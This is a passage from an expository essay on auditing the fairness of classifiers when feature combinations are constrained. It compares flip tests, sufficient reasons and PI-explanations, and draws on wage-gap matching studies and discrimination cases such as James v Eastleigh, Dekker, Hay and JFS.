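As with the adoption agency, an audit of the whole classifier still detects the company's discrimination, because a man and a woman who have not taken the leave are both possible and get different decisions. But if the woman who took the leave complains about her own case, the company could tell her that no man with her leave record has ever received a bonus. This is true but irrelevant, because women who did not take the leave don't get bonuses either.

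### When nobody has a counterpart

In a harder case from Cooper and Bousdira, the whole classifier passes the repeated flip test. It has three yes/no features, a, b and c, and only a is protected. A constraint makes a true exactly when only one of b and c is true. The classifier outputs the value of a. The table also gives the output of a different rule, "exactly one of b and c".

| b | c | a | Rule "a" | "Exactly one of b and c" | Can it occur? |
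|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Each setting of b and c allows only one value of a, so no two people can share b and c but differ in a. The constrained flip test therefore has no pairs to compare, and every rule passes it. There are 16 such rules, one for each way to assign a yes or a no to the four feasible inputs.

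The verdict on the rule "a" is different under PI-explanations. Together, b = 1 and c = 0 guarantee acceptance, but they cover only one feasible input, whereas a = 1 covers both inputs the rule accepts. The same reasoning applies to the other three feasible inputs. So {a} is the only explanation for each decision, and every decision is unfair.

The adoption agency from the previous section could end up in this position. Suppose everyone in its area belongs to one of two races. Let a mean that the parents are of different races, b that the child's race matches the first parent's, and c that it matches the second's. With two races, the parents differ exactly when the child matches only one of them. So an agency that refuses every mixed-race couple and accepts everyone else will pass. With three or more races, it would fail, because the auditor could compare a mixed-race couple with a same-race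 couple where the child matches neither parent in both cases.

### Filling in the impossible cases

Cooper and Bousdira prove that a classifier passes the constrained flip test on every feasible input exactly when some choice of outputs for the impossible inputs would make it pass the ordinary flip test everywhere.

To see why, group all inputs, possible or not, by their unprotected values. A classifier passes the ordinary flip test everywhere when it gives all the inputs in each group the same output. Suppose a classifier passes the constrained flip test. It must then give the same output to all the possible inputs in a group, and we can assign that output to the group's impossible inputs too. If a group has no possible inputs, we assign any single output to the whole group. The resulting classifier gives only one output in each group, so it passes the ordinary test.

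For the other direction, suppose the classifier passes the ordinary test under some choice of outputs for the impossible cases. Then feasible inputs in the same group have the same output. Filling in the impossible cases did not change these outputs, so the original classifier passes the constrained test.

In the a, b, c example, this procedure turns the rule "a" into "exactly one of b and c", which does not use a. In the training-course example, it turns the long rule into the short one. It cannot make the rule of the company that pays bonuses only to men pass the flip test, because feasible inputs for employees who did not take the leave already give two different outputs.

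If a classifier passes the ordinary flip test everywhere, its output can be worked out from the unprotected features alone. So the constrained flip test checks whether the protected feature could be left out without changing anyone's decision. This is a weaker requirement than having an explanation free of protected features. In the a, b, c example, the rule could omit a, but only by using b and c to work out its value.

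### Is it enough that the protected feature could be left out?

This standard has several advantages. A company that passes can offer an equivalent rule that doesn't use the protected feature. If it fails, it has to justify treating two specific possible people differently. The test also takes less computation than a search for PI-explanations.

The constrained flip test is also more tolerant of features that reveal a protected one but have a legitimate use. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning from Barocas and Selbst that criteria relevant to a sound decision can also be reliable proxies for a protected group. Withholding them often removes information that a lender or an employer has good reason to use. An employer might have a sound reason for the rule "exactly one of b and c", and might apply it without looking at a. The constrained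 flip test clears both this employer and one who set out to select people by a. PI-explanations also give the two employers the same verdict, because they depend only on the decisions.

The test becomes easier to pass as the unprotected features reveal more about the protected one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the removal of protected features ineffective for this reason. If removing a feature is ineffective, showing that a company could have removed it is a weak defence.

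A company could exploit this. Suppose the employer that pays bonuses only to men adds a column for each person's identity number, which starts with 1 for men and 2 for women. No man can share a number with a woman, so the comparison that exposed the company is no longer possible, and the classifier passes even though nobody's bonus has changed. The PI-explanation for a woman's refusal is still {female}, because her identity number covers only her. An alert auditor would not treat the identity number as an ordinary unprotected feature, but the constrained flip test doesn't show that this is necessary.

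A more basic objection is that comparing people who differ only in a protected feature is just one way to look for discrimination. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) discusses a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. One comparison holds everything in the file fixed except race, so it might pair a Black person arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, with a White person arrested there. Another lets the rest of the file vary with race, so it might pair the same Black person with a White person arrested on the Upper East Side.

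Let y(1, v) be the prosecutor's response to a Black arrestee whose file otherwise contains v, and y(0, v) the response to a White arrestee whose file is otherwise the same. The all-else-equal effect is the average of y(1, v) − y(0, v) over one shared distribution of files. The within-race effect is the average of y(1, v) over Black arrestees' files minus the average of y(0, v) over White arrestees' files.

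The choice can change the result. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates, the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive. Leavitt regards both as genuine effects of race that are relevant to different questions. A researcher can also combine the two approaches. In a study of police violence, a researcher could sensibly hold fixed whether a civilian was openly carrying a weapon, because that bears on whether force was lawful, while letting dress and neighbourhood vary by race.

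The within-race comparison does not need matched pairs, so it would immediately expose the rule "a", which approves everyone with a = 1 and rejects everyone with a = 0. But like statistical parity, it can also flag a lender that uses only income and savings, so it is a poor replacement for the flip test if the aim is to find out what an individual decision depends on.

### People without counterparts in wage studies

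Economists ran into a version of the missing-counterpart problem when they tried to measure how much less women earn than comparable men. Some women have a combination of age, education and other traits that no man in the data has. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, or a lack of common support.

The usual method, the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, fits a wage equation to the men in the data and uses it to predict what each woman would have earned as a man. It gives a prediction even when no man has her traits, but that prediction then depends entirely on the form of the equation, much as a classifier's output for an impossible person depends on how someone happened to write the formula.

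Hugo Ñopo, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, proposed an alternative. Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, compares women only with men who have the same recorded traits, and accounts separately for people who have no match. The method divides the wage gap into four parts:

- the difference in pay between matched women and men after reweighting the men to have the same mix of traits as the women, which the recorded traits cannot explain
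- the part due to matched men and women having different mixes of the same traits
- the part due to men with no female match, which is their share of all men multiplied by the amount by which their average wage exceeds that of matched men
- the part due to women with no male match, which is their share of all women multiplied by the amount by which their average wage falls short of that of matched women

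*The Gender Wage Gap in Peru 1986-2000* (Ñopo, 2004) applied the method to surveys of workers aged 14 and over in metropolitan Lima between 1986 and 2000. It matched workers on age, years of schooling, whether they were married and whether they were born in Lima. Even with only these four traits, 30% of working women and 23% of working men had no match.

In Ñopo's 2004 working paper on the matching method, men earned on average 45% more per hour than women. The paper attributes 11 percentage points of this gap to people without a match and 6 points to different mixes of traits among matched men and women. The remaining 28 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, are unexplained. They may reflect discrimination or differences that the surveys did not record.

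The men without a match earned more than other men, while the women without a match earned less than other women. When Ñopo also considered work history, the men without female counterparts included highly educated men with more than ten years in management. Ñopo suggests that the pay gap due to such men may reflect unequal access to the qualifications and careers that employers reward. Dropping them from the study, or counting them as evidence of equal treatment, would hide that possibility.

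The problem grows quickly with the number of traits. In *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021) used Ñopo's method on a Swiss survey covering 1.7 million employees. When they matched on management position, education and age, every woman in the private sector had a male counterpart. With the ten traits that mattered most for men's wages, 55% of these women had none. With every recorded trait, 89% had none, compared with 70% of women in the public sector.

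As the matching became stricter, the unexplained gap in the private sector fell from 13.4% to 4.2%. Closer matching probably accounts for some of the fall, but the women who remained in the comparison also had different jobs from those who dropped out, so the fall doesn't show that most of the gap was an illusion. Strittmatter and Wunsch point out that nobody can estimate the gap for women who lack comparable men.

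If a Swiss man with a rare but possible combination of traits is missing from the survey, these economists have no wage to look up. An auditor of a classifier doesn't have this problem, because the classifier will give a decision for any possible person, whether or not that person has ever applied. The auditor lacks a counterpart only when the constraints rule one out, and in that case more data won't supply one.

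One response is to look for an equivalent person in the other group instead of an identical one. Sonna and Grastien do this by translating some of a person's features into values that play the same role for the other group. To audit a favourable decision about a man called Yahya, they construct a woman whose features differ from his but who also counts as having a good score. She gets the same outcome, so they judge the decision fair. For the woman who took three months' parental leave, the equivalent might be a man who took the longest leave the law allows him. This gives the auditor a man to compare her with, but someone has to decide what counts as equivalent, and the company may dispute that choice.

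A simpler improvement is to follow Ñopo and report people without counterparts separately, so that "no difference found" never includes cases where the auditor had nothing to compare. Under the home-working rule from the previous section, the constrained flip test passes all 11 feasible kinds of employee, but only six have a possible counterpart of the other sex. The other five are part-time women who took leave both before and after the birth, and full-time and part-time men who took only one of the two periods. All three unfair decisions are among these five. The two decisions about full-time men are fair, so a missing counterpart is a reason to examine the explanations, not a sign of unfairness in itself.

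## Does the verdict depend on which explanations are counted?

Over the feasible inputs, the woman who took three months' leave has two sufficient reasons for not getting a bonus: she is a woman, and she took the leave. An auditor who counts both can clear the company by citing the leave, but one who counts only PI-explanations cannot. Auditors can also disagree about whether one acceptable reason is enough or all of them must be acceptable.

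### Four standards for a decision

As with PI-explanations, call a sufficient reason fair if it contains no protected feature. The two choices then give four standards that a decision might have to meet over the feasible inputs:

- At least one sufficient reason is fair.
- Every sufficient reason is fair.
- At least one PI-explanation is fair, which is existential fairness.
- Every PI-explanation is fair, which is universal fairness.

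A decision has a fair sufficient reason exactly when it passes the constrained flip test. Darwiche and Hirth's proof for the case without constraints also works here once the impossible inputs are left out.

The standards run from strictest to weakest, and each implies the next. Every PI-explanation is a sufficient reason, and every decision has at least one PI-explanation. So a decision whose sufficient reasons are all fair is universally fair, a universally fair decision is existentially fair, and an existentially fair decision passes the constrained flip test.

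Without constraints, sufficient reasons and PI-explanations are the same, so the four standards reduce to two, one requiring at least one fair reason and the other requiring every reason to be fair. These two can still differ. Robin's college admission met only the first, because two of her reasons were fair and three mentioned her rich hometown.

The table applies the four standards to three decisions from the previous sections: the free training course for someone with no job and no maternity leave, the adoption by a couple of the child's own race, and the refusal of a bonus to the woman who took maternity leave.

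| Decision | Inputs counted | Sufficient reasons | Some reason fair? | Every reason fair? | Some PI-explanation fair? | Every PI-explanation fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | all | {not employed, not on leave} | no | no | no | no |
| Training course | feasible | {not employed} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adoption | all | {s1, s2} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adoption | feasible | {s}, {s1, s2} | yes | no | no | no |
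| Bonus refusal | all | {female} | no | no | no | no |
| Bonus refusal | feasible | {female}, {took leave} | yes | no | no | no |

Taking the constraint into account makes the training-course decision fair under all four standards. The adoption decision stays fair under the constrained flip test and becomes unfair under the other three. The bonus refusal becomes fair under the constrained flip test and stays unfair under the other three.

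### Which errors can each standard produce?

Under the flip test, a constraint can only remove possible witnesses. A decision that passes when the auditor counts impossible inputs will therefore also pass when the auditor leaves them out. So if the constrained flip test is the standard, ignoring constraints can cause false alarms but never false clearances. The bonus refusal is a false alarm by that standard, since its only witness is a man who took leave that men cannot take.

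The reasons themselves lead to the same result. A sufficient reason over all inputs still guarantees the decision over the feasible ones, though some of its values may no longer be needed. Cooper and Amgoud prove that some part of it is always a sufficient reason under the constraints. Deleting values cannot introduce a protected feature, so if the original reason is fair, that part is fair too.

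This also means that each constraint an auditor accepts can only help a company pass the flip test. A cautious auditor using this test could ignore a doubtful constraint, because at worst that would cause a false alarm.

The same caution does not work for the other three standards, because constraints can create new reasons as well as shorten old ones. In the adoption example, s = 1 becomes a sufficient reason only after the auditor removes the impossible rows. The old reason {s1, s2} is still sufficient, so the decision still passes the flip test. But the new reason contains the protected feature, and its wider coverage displaces the old one.

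The adoption decision is thus a false clearance under all three standards, and the training-course decision is a false alarm. Whichever standard an auditor uses, ignoring constraints could lead them to wrongly clear a decision or wrongly flag one.

### Should a narrower reason count?

The constrained flip test and existential fairness both require one fair reason, so their verdicts differ only because PI-explanations leave out reasons with smaller coverage. Researchers who study explanations disagree about whether to leave such reasons out.

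Cooper and Amgoud's first argument for doing so is that some explanations are redundant. If a classifier outputs "yes" for every woman, there is no need to add that it outputs "yes" for pregnant women. They also object to a narrower reason that names a feature the classifier does not use, and so is sufficient only because of a constraint. They call such an explanation logically correct but superfluous.

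The leave is a superfluous reason of this kind, because the company's formula depends only on sex. Yet the company passes the constrained flip test because of the leave.

Cooper and Amgoud turn the idea into a requirement they call independence, under which one explanation of a decision should imply another only if the second also implies the first. Sufficient reasons can violate this requirement, but PI-explanations always satisfy it. Cooper and Amgoud conclude that earlier definitions, including Gorji and Rubin's, only partly deal with constraints.

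Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, agreed that a coverage requirement might be reasonable, but they wanted to keep the shorter reasons. As an example, they trained a decision tree on data from 6,945 head-injury patients in a clinical trial. The tree used eleven variables to predict whether a patient would make at least a moderate recovery by six months, and it was right about 76% of the time on test cases. The data had a separate yes/no column for each category of a variable, including seven for age.

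For one patient with a favourable prediction, they found two reasons that differed in coverage:

- The patient is in age band 1, motor category 5 and pupil category 1.
- The patient is not in age band 6, not in age band 7, and is in motor category 5 and pupil category 1.

The three-value reason covers one age band and the four-value reason covers five. Only the longer one is a PI-explanation. Gorji and Rubin report both, because they see no basis for choosing between brevity and generality without knowing which the reader prefers.

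Brevity is valuable when explanations get long. In the same study, Gorji and Rubin examined 5,440 inputs that had no reason of one or two values. Taking the constraints into account raised the share whose shortest reason had three values from 27% to 56%. But in the example of the single patient, the longer reason is hardly more complicated, because "not in age band 6 or 7" is a single condition on age that takes two columns to express.

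Fairness auditors would not disagree about that example either. If age were protected, both reasons would contain a protected feature, and the prediction would fail all four standards. Gorji and Rubin asked which explanations are useful to a reader, and they mention the study of classifier bias only as something their work makes possible. A reader who wants to check a prediction quickly may well prefer the shorter reason. An auditor has a different problem, because a company can cite a narrow reason to avoid mentioning a broad one.

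Leaving out narrower reasons makes it harder to find one fair reason but easier for all the remaining reasons to be fair, so it can make an audit harsher or more lenient. For example, an employer might offer prenatal check-ups to pregnant employees, where sex is protected and pregnancy is not. The employer refuses a man who asks for a check-up. Two reasons are each sufficient for the refusal: he is not pregnant, and he is male. The second contains the protected feature, so the decision fails if every sufficient reason has to be fair. But "not pregnant" covers all the men and also the women who are not pregnant, so "male" is not a PI-explanation. Only "not pregnant" remains, which makes the refusal universally fair, and that seems right.

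The check-up example also shows that Darwiche and Hirth's test for a biased classifier is not valid when inputs are constrained. The test calls a classifier biased if any sufficient reason for one of its decisions contains a protected feature. Its proof changes a person's protected features and assumes the resulting input is possible. In the example, "male" is a sufficient reason, but the employer treats everyone with the same pregnancy status alike, so no two possible people who differ only in protected features get different decisions.

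For judging fairness, the case for the coverage requirement therefore looks stronger than the case against it. The requirement stops the company from using the leave as an excuse and an auditor from objecting to the prenatal check-ups. But an employer can also fail under it despite having a sound reason for using the narrower features, as happened with the rule "exactly one of b and c" in the previous section.

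### Is one fair explanation enough?

Even auditors who agree to count only PI-explanations must choose between existential and universal fairness. Cooper and Bousdira show the difference with an example in which a constraint makes two yes/no features, a and b, always equal. Only a is protected, and the classifier outputs its value. Each decision has two PI-explanations, {a} and {b}, which have the same coverage, so neither displaces the other. The classifier is therefore existentially fair but not universally fair.

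Suppose a country pays a state pension to everyone over 67 and to nobody else, and a museum lets pensioners in free. Age is a protected feature, but receiving a pension is not. A visitor's free entry has two explanations, "over 67" and "receives a pension". They apply to exactly the same people, so no one can tell from the museum's decisions which one it used.

Under universal fairness, the museum could not use the pension at all. If it also required visitors to live locally, the explanation "local and receives a pension" would have a counterpart, "local and over 67". Every explanation that contains the stand-in has such a counterpart, so requiring all explanations to be fair has the same effect as protecting the stand-in too. In the two-feature example, only classifiers that give everyone the same answer would then be fair.

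Explanation software may hide this problem by showing only one of the twins. Cooper and Amgoud suggest keeping a single representative of each group of explanations with the same coverage, to avoid duplicates. Gorji and Rubin also keep one, chosen arbitrarily, which reduced eight reasons to two in the head-injury example. Keeping one is sensible for a doctor reading a prediction but dangerous in a fairness audit. The museum's decision would look universally fair if the software kept "receives a pension", but unfair if it kept "over 67". Cooper and Bousdira keep all the twins, so their verdicts do not depend on this choice.

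The adoption agency example gives a less extreme comparison. Cooper and Bousdira consider two other rules for the agency: "s1 and s2", which requires the child to match both parents, and "s1 or s2", which requires a match with at least one. The only protected feature is still s, whether the parents match each other.

| Couple | s1, s2, s | "s1 and s2" | PI-explanations | "s1 or s2" | PI-explanations |
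|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-race, child matches neither | 0, 0, 0 | refuse | {s1}, {s2}, {s} | refuse | {s1, s2} |
| Same-race, child matches neither | 0, 0, 1 | refuse | {s1}, {s2} | refuse | {s1, s2} |
| Mixed-race, child matches second parent | 0, 1, 0 | refuse | {s1}, {s} | accept | {s2} |
| Mixed-race, child matches first parent | 1, 0, 0 | refuse | {s2}, {s} | accept | {s1} |
| Same-race, child matches both | 1, 1, 1 | accept | {s1, s2}, {s1, s}, {s2, s} | accept | {s1}, {s2} |

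With "s1 and s2", every decision has an explanation that leaves out s. The agency can tell each refused couple that the child does not match one of them, a factor it may legitimately consider. But no mixed-race couple can adopt, and {s} is an explanation for the refusal of every such couple, so the rule is existentially but not universally fair. With "s1 or s2", no PI-explanation contains s, so the rule is universally fair.

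In the check-up example, "male" did not survive as an explanation because "not pregnant" accounts for the refusal of every man. Here, {s} survives because neither s1 = 0 nor s2 = 0 accounts for the refusal of every mixed-race couple. Each leaves out the couples whose child matches the corresponding parent. If a rule refuses everyone with some protected value, that value will appear as a PI-explanation unless a broader explanation covers the whole group.

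This allows universal fairness to detect a kind of exclusion that existential fairness misses. The employer described earlier interviewed only former pupils of a certain school who were old enough to have attended when it admitted only boys. One fair explanation for rejecting a woman who went there later is that she is not old enough. But being too young does not explain the rejection of older women who never attended, and not having attended does not explain hers. Being a woman explains both, so {female} is also a PI-explanation, and her rejection is not universally fair. Weerts and colleagues regard this sort of requirement as inherently discriminatory, so they would probably welcome that result.

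The adoption example has only five feasible kinds of couple, so there are 32 possible rules for deciding which to accept. The table shows how many of these rules meet each of the four standards on all five decisions.

| Standard for every decision | Rules that pass, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Some sufficient reason is fair (constrained flip test) | 16 |
| Some PI-explanation is fair (existential fairness) | 14 |
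| Every PI-explanation is fair (universal fairness) | 8 |
| Every sufficient reason is fair | 2 |

The two rules that pass the constrained flip test but are not existentially fair are "the child matches exactly one parent" and its opposite. The first rule rejects all same-race couples. For a couple who both match the child, the fair reason {s1, s2} covers only couples like them, while {s} covers every same-race couple.

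At the other end, if every sufficient reason must be fair, the only rules that pass are "accept everyone" and "refuse everyone". Even "the child matches the first parent" fails, although it ignores whether the parents match each other. If the child matches the second parent and the parents match each other, the child also matches the first parent, so {s2, s} is a sufficient reason for accepting that couple. It would be hard to defend a standard that rejects a rule because someone could work out its answer indirectly. Universal fairness accepts this rule because it doesn't count {s2, s} when {s1} covers more couples.

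Cooper and Bousdira propose existential fairness, but they think the choice between it and universal fairness should depend on the application. They accept that existential fairness may not be enough for the rule "s1 and s2" if refusing all mixed-race couples counts as discrimination, especially since the agency could use a universally fair rule instead. When an unprotected feature is a perfect stand-in for a protected one, the only universally fair rule may be to treat everyone the same.

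Whether an alternative is good enough depends on the rule's purpose. If the agency wants each child to share a race with at least one parent, "s1 or s2" achieves this and the stricter rule is hard to justify. If it insists on a match with both parents, no rule that meets this aim can accept a mixed-race couple. The auditor would then have to decide whether the aim itself is acceptable, which cannot be determined from the explanations.

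## Which features should count as protected?

In the previous section, an employer's refusal to give a man a prenatal check-up was universally fair only because pregnancy was unprotected. If the auditor treats pregnancy as protected, as well as sex, the explanation {not pregnant} contains a protected feature, so the refusal is unfair. The fairness tests take the list of protected features as given, but several court cases have been about what belongs on it.

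### Free swimming for pensioners

Eastleigh Borough Council, in England, let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. Mr James was 61 and had to pay 75p, while his wife, also 61, got in free. He sued for sex discrimination. In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in his favour by three votes to two.

Four yes/no features (male, reached 60, reached 65 and pensionable) are enough to model the case, although neither the judges nor Cooper and Bousdira present it this way. Only six of the 16 combinations are feasible.

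| Person | Reached 60 | Reached 65 | Pensionable | Swims free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman under 60 | no | no | no | no |
| Woman aged 60 to 64 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Woman aged 65 or over | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Man under 60 | no | no | no | no |
| Man aged 60 to 64 | yes | no | no | no |
| Man aged 65 or over | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose sex is the only protected feature, since British law did not yet prohibit age discrimination. Two facts are each sufficient reason to charge Mr James: he is not pensionable, and he is a man under 65. "Not pensionable" covers all men under 65 and also women under 60, so {not pensionable} is the only PI-explanation and the charge is universally fair. The charge also passes the constrained flip test, because changing only his sex produces a woman of 61 who is not pensionable, and who therefore could not exist.

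Lord Griffiths, who dissented, explained the charge in the same way. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009) quotes his answer to the question of whether the council charged Mr James because he was a man: "no, they refused because he was not an old age pensioner".

The majority compared Mr James with a real woman, his wife. Lord Bridge asked whether Mr James, who was 61, would have received the same treatment as her but for his sex. Mrs James was pensionable, so this comparison changes both sex and pensionable status. It is a flip test with both features protected and Mrs James as the witness.

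*Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*, a summary of the case, gives Lord Bridge's reason for letting both features change. He called "pensionable age" a convenient shorthand for the age of 60 in a woman and 65 in a man, and said it could make no difference whether the council used the shorthand or spelled out what it meant.

Deleting the pensionable column changes the PI-explanations. The rule must then be written in full, so that people swim free if they have reached 65, or if they are women who have reached 60. Everyone pays the same as before, but the only sufficient reason for charging Mr James is now that he is a man under 65, so the decision is unfair. The council could make the decision look universally fair again by adding a column that it can work out from the others.

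An auditor could prevent this by replacing "pensionable" with its definition or by protecting the pensionable column. If the auditor uses the definition, only the decisions about people aged 60 to 64 are unfair, because sex makes a difference only for them. Everyone else's decision has a fair PI-explanation. If the auditor keeps the column and protects it, all six decisions are unfair, even the charge to a man of 30 who would also have paid as a woman. Being under 60 guarantees his charge, but "not pensionable" covers more people, which rules out "under 60" as a PI-explanation. Using the definition therefore seems the better correction when a formula containing a protected feature defines another feature completely.

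### Pregnancy and marriage

An auditor can replace pension age with a formula in sex and age, because those two features determine it. Many women are not pregnant, and no formula in the other columns can replace the pregnancy column, so the auditor has to decide whether to protect pregnancy itself.

The European Court of Justice faced this question in *Dekker v Stichting Vormingscentrum Voor Jong Volwassenen*, also decided in 1990. A Dutch employer considered a pregnant applicant suitable for a job but refused to hire her. The employer was worried about the cost, because the rules on sick pay treated absence for pregnancy like absence for illness. If only sex is protected and only women can be pregnant, the refusal passes every test in the previous sections that uses PI-explanations, because its explanation is {pregnant} and the applicant has no male counterpart.

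The court nevertheless found direct sex discrimination. According to inimoigustegiid.ee's *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, and the employer's expected financial loss does not justify the refusal. It also made no difference that no man had applied. This reasoning resembles Sonna and Grastien's definition of bias, but that definition cannot settle which features to protect on its own, because it also classifies the prenatal check-ups as biased.

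The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in Geduldig v. Aiello (1974). California ran a disability insurance scheme for workers that did not cover normal pregnancy. The court held that this was not sex discrimination under the Constitution, because the scheme separated pregnant women from everyone else, a group that included women as well as men. An auditor who leaves pregnancy unprotected reasons in much the same way. In 1978 Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which made pregnancy discrimination a form of sex discrimination in employment. In effect, the Act made pregnancy a protected feature for employers, without changing the court's reading of the Constitution.

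A dispute about marriage raised the same problem for sexual orientation. Frédéric Hay worked for a French bank that gave employees extra leave and a bonus when they married. He entered a civil partnership with a man in 2007, when French law allowed only opposite-sex couples to marry, and the bank refused him both benefits. In 2013 the European Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, because gay employees could not meet the condition. Employees in opposite-sex civil partnerships did not get the benefits either, so "not married" covers more people than "in a same-sex couple". It is also the only PI-explanation for the refusal, which means the refusal is judged fair if marital status is unprotected.

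Hay's case has the same logical form as the refusal of a prenatal check-up to a man. In both, a constraint prevents everyone with some protected value from meeting a condition, and other people fail to meet it too. Replacing "same-sex couple" with "man" and "married" with "pregnant" makes the two tables identical. So any test based only on the constraints and the decisions must give the same verdict on both, unless the auditor protects marriage and not pregnancy. The cases differ in the purpose of the benefit. Pregnancy is the reason for offering prenatal care, whereas it is hard to see why one couple's commitment deserves extra leave and another's does not.

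Courts have not treated cases of this form alike. European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, in which a condition applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. The distinction matters because an employer can usually defend indirect discrimination by showing that the condition is justified. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bull and another v Hall and another* (2013), Lady Hale discusses Schnorbus, an earlier European case of the same form. It concerned a condition of army service, which men could meet and women could not, but the European court called the discrimination indirect.

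In Bull v Hall, the Christian owners of a hotel in Cornwall let double rooms only to married opposite-sex couples, and turned away two men in a civil partnership. Lady Hale would have called a simple marriage requirement indirect discrimination, because the owners also turned away unmarried opposite-sex couples. But civil partnership was then open only to same-sex couples and had almost the same legal effect as marriage, so she compared civil partners with married couples. Between those two groups, the hotel's policy matched sexual orientation exactly. All five judges found that the owners had broken the law, three on the basis of direct discrimination and two on the basis of indirect discrimination.

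Lady Hale also described the swimming case as one of exact correspondence, but the correspondence is exact only among people aged 60 to 64. Below 60 and from 65 upwards, men and women paid the same. So whether a feature corresponds exactly to a protected one can depend on which people the court compares, and an auditor has to make the same choice.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have been too ready to treat biased algorithms as cases of indirect discrimination. They think a program can discriminate directly, even if nobody intended it to, when it relies on a proxy that is inseparable from a protected characteristic. If so, an employer could not defend the program in a British court just by showing that the proxy was useful. A learned model can also combine several columns into a proxy, as the home-working rule did, so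 there may be no single feature like "pensionable" to add to the list of protected features.

### Protecting whatever a protected feature influences

Courts can decide which features to protect one case at a time, but an auditor with hundreds of columns needs a general rule. One option is to protect every feature that a constraint links to a protected one, but Cooper and Bousdira reject this as too strong. For example, constraints link maternity leave to both sex and employment. It seems natural to protect maternity leave along with sex. But once maternity leave is protected, the rule would protect employment too, even though both men and women can have jobs or not have them.

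They suggest following causes instead. A causal graph has an arrow from one feature to another if the first is a cause of the second. Sex and employment each have an arrow to maternity leave, but maternity leave has no arrow back to employment. The auditor starts at the protected features and adds every feature reachable by following arrows forwards. In this graph, starting from sex adds maternity leave but not employment.

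Cooper and Bousdira call the resulting standard fairness through causal independence. A classifier meets it if its decisions can be written as a function of features that cannot be reached from any protected feature by following the arrows in the causal graph. The graph may include causes that the classifier's data do not record. The standard is a logical version of counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Roughly, a prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had their protected feature been different, with everything it influences changing accordingly. Kusner and colleagues define this using probabilities, while Cooper and Bousdira's version depends only on whether a path of arrows exists.

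In the swimming case, the law uses both sex and age to set pension age, so both have arrows to pensionable and the causal rule protects it. Mr and Mrs James were the same age and only one paid, so the council's decisions cannot be written as a function of age alone, and its policy fails. Free swimming for everyone over 60, or for everyone over 65, would pass. Hay's bank and Dekker's employer also fail, because sexual orientation influenced who could marry and sex influences who can become pregnant. The causal rule agrees with the courts in all three cases. The company that hid its bias behind identity numbers would also fail.

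Unfortunately, it also makes the employer's offer of prenatal check-ups count as unfair, and it may make employment a protected feature after all. Cooper and Bousdira are right that no constraint links sex to having a job, but an influence can be much weaker than a constraint. If some employers prefer men, or if mothers leave work more often than fathers to look after children, the graph needs an arrow from sex to employment. The free training course for unemployed people would then count as unfair, even under the short rule that never mentions maternity leave. Income and occupation would soon become protected too, which might leave a lender with few features to base its decisions on.

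Leaving out so many features can cause other problems. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* that excluding variables may make a classifier less fair between subgroups. They recommend starting with all the potentially relevant variables so that the model does not miss patterns in minority groups. Their argument is about training a model, so an auditor can still count a feature as protected, but it is a reason not to delete a feature from the data just because it is protected.

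The causal rule can also protect too little, because it follows arrows in only one direction. In the JFS case, an oversubscribed Jewish school in London gave preference to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. That recognition depended on whether the child's mother was Jewish by descent or by Orthodox conversion. The school turned down a boy whose mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. Five of the nine UK Supreme Court judges held that this was direct racial discrimination, although Lord Phillips stressed that he was not criticising the policy on moral grounds.

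A mother's descent influences her child's ethnic origin, but not the reverse. If an auditor protects only the child's origin, no causal path leads from it to the mother's descent, so a classifier may use her descent freely. The auditor would have to add the parents' origins to the list of protected features by hand. The judges did not face this difficulty, because the Race Relations Act prohibited discrimination on grounds of "ethnic or national origins", and they had to decide whether a test of maternal descent fell within those words.

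### Acceptable grounds

Some critics object that the causal rule protects too much. The usual reply is that a decision may legitimately depend on some features that sex or race influences. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) call these resolving variables. The auditor still follows the arrows out from sex but stops at any resolving variable, so a feature is protected only if some path reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

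The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra explain in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) that women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and that the process as a whole was considered legal. Sex influenced the choice of department, but an admissions model could still use that choice. If department is such a resolving variable, a lower overall admission rate for women is not in itself evidence of unfairness.

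This also gives the right answer for the check-ups, provided that pregnancy is a resolving variable for prenatal care and not for hiring. Whether a feature is resolving depends on the decision, so an auditor cannot make one list for all of an employer's decisions. In the swimming case, the council wanted to help people whose income had fallen when they retired. It might have defended a discount based on income, even though sex influences income, because income directly affects who can afford to swim. Pension age was a poor substitute for income, since a man of 61 may have retired and a woman of 61 may still be working.

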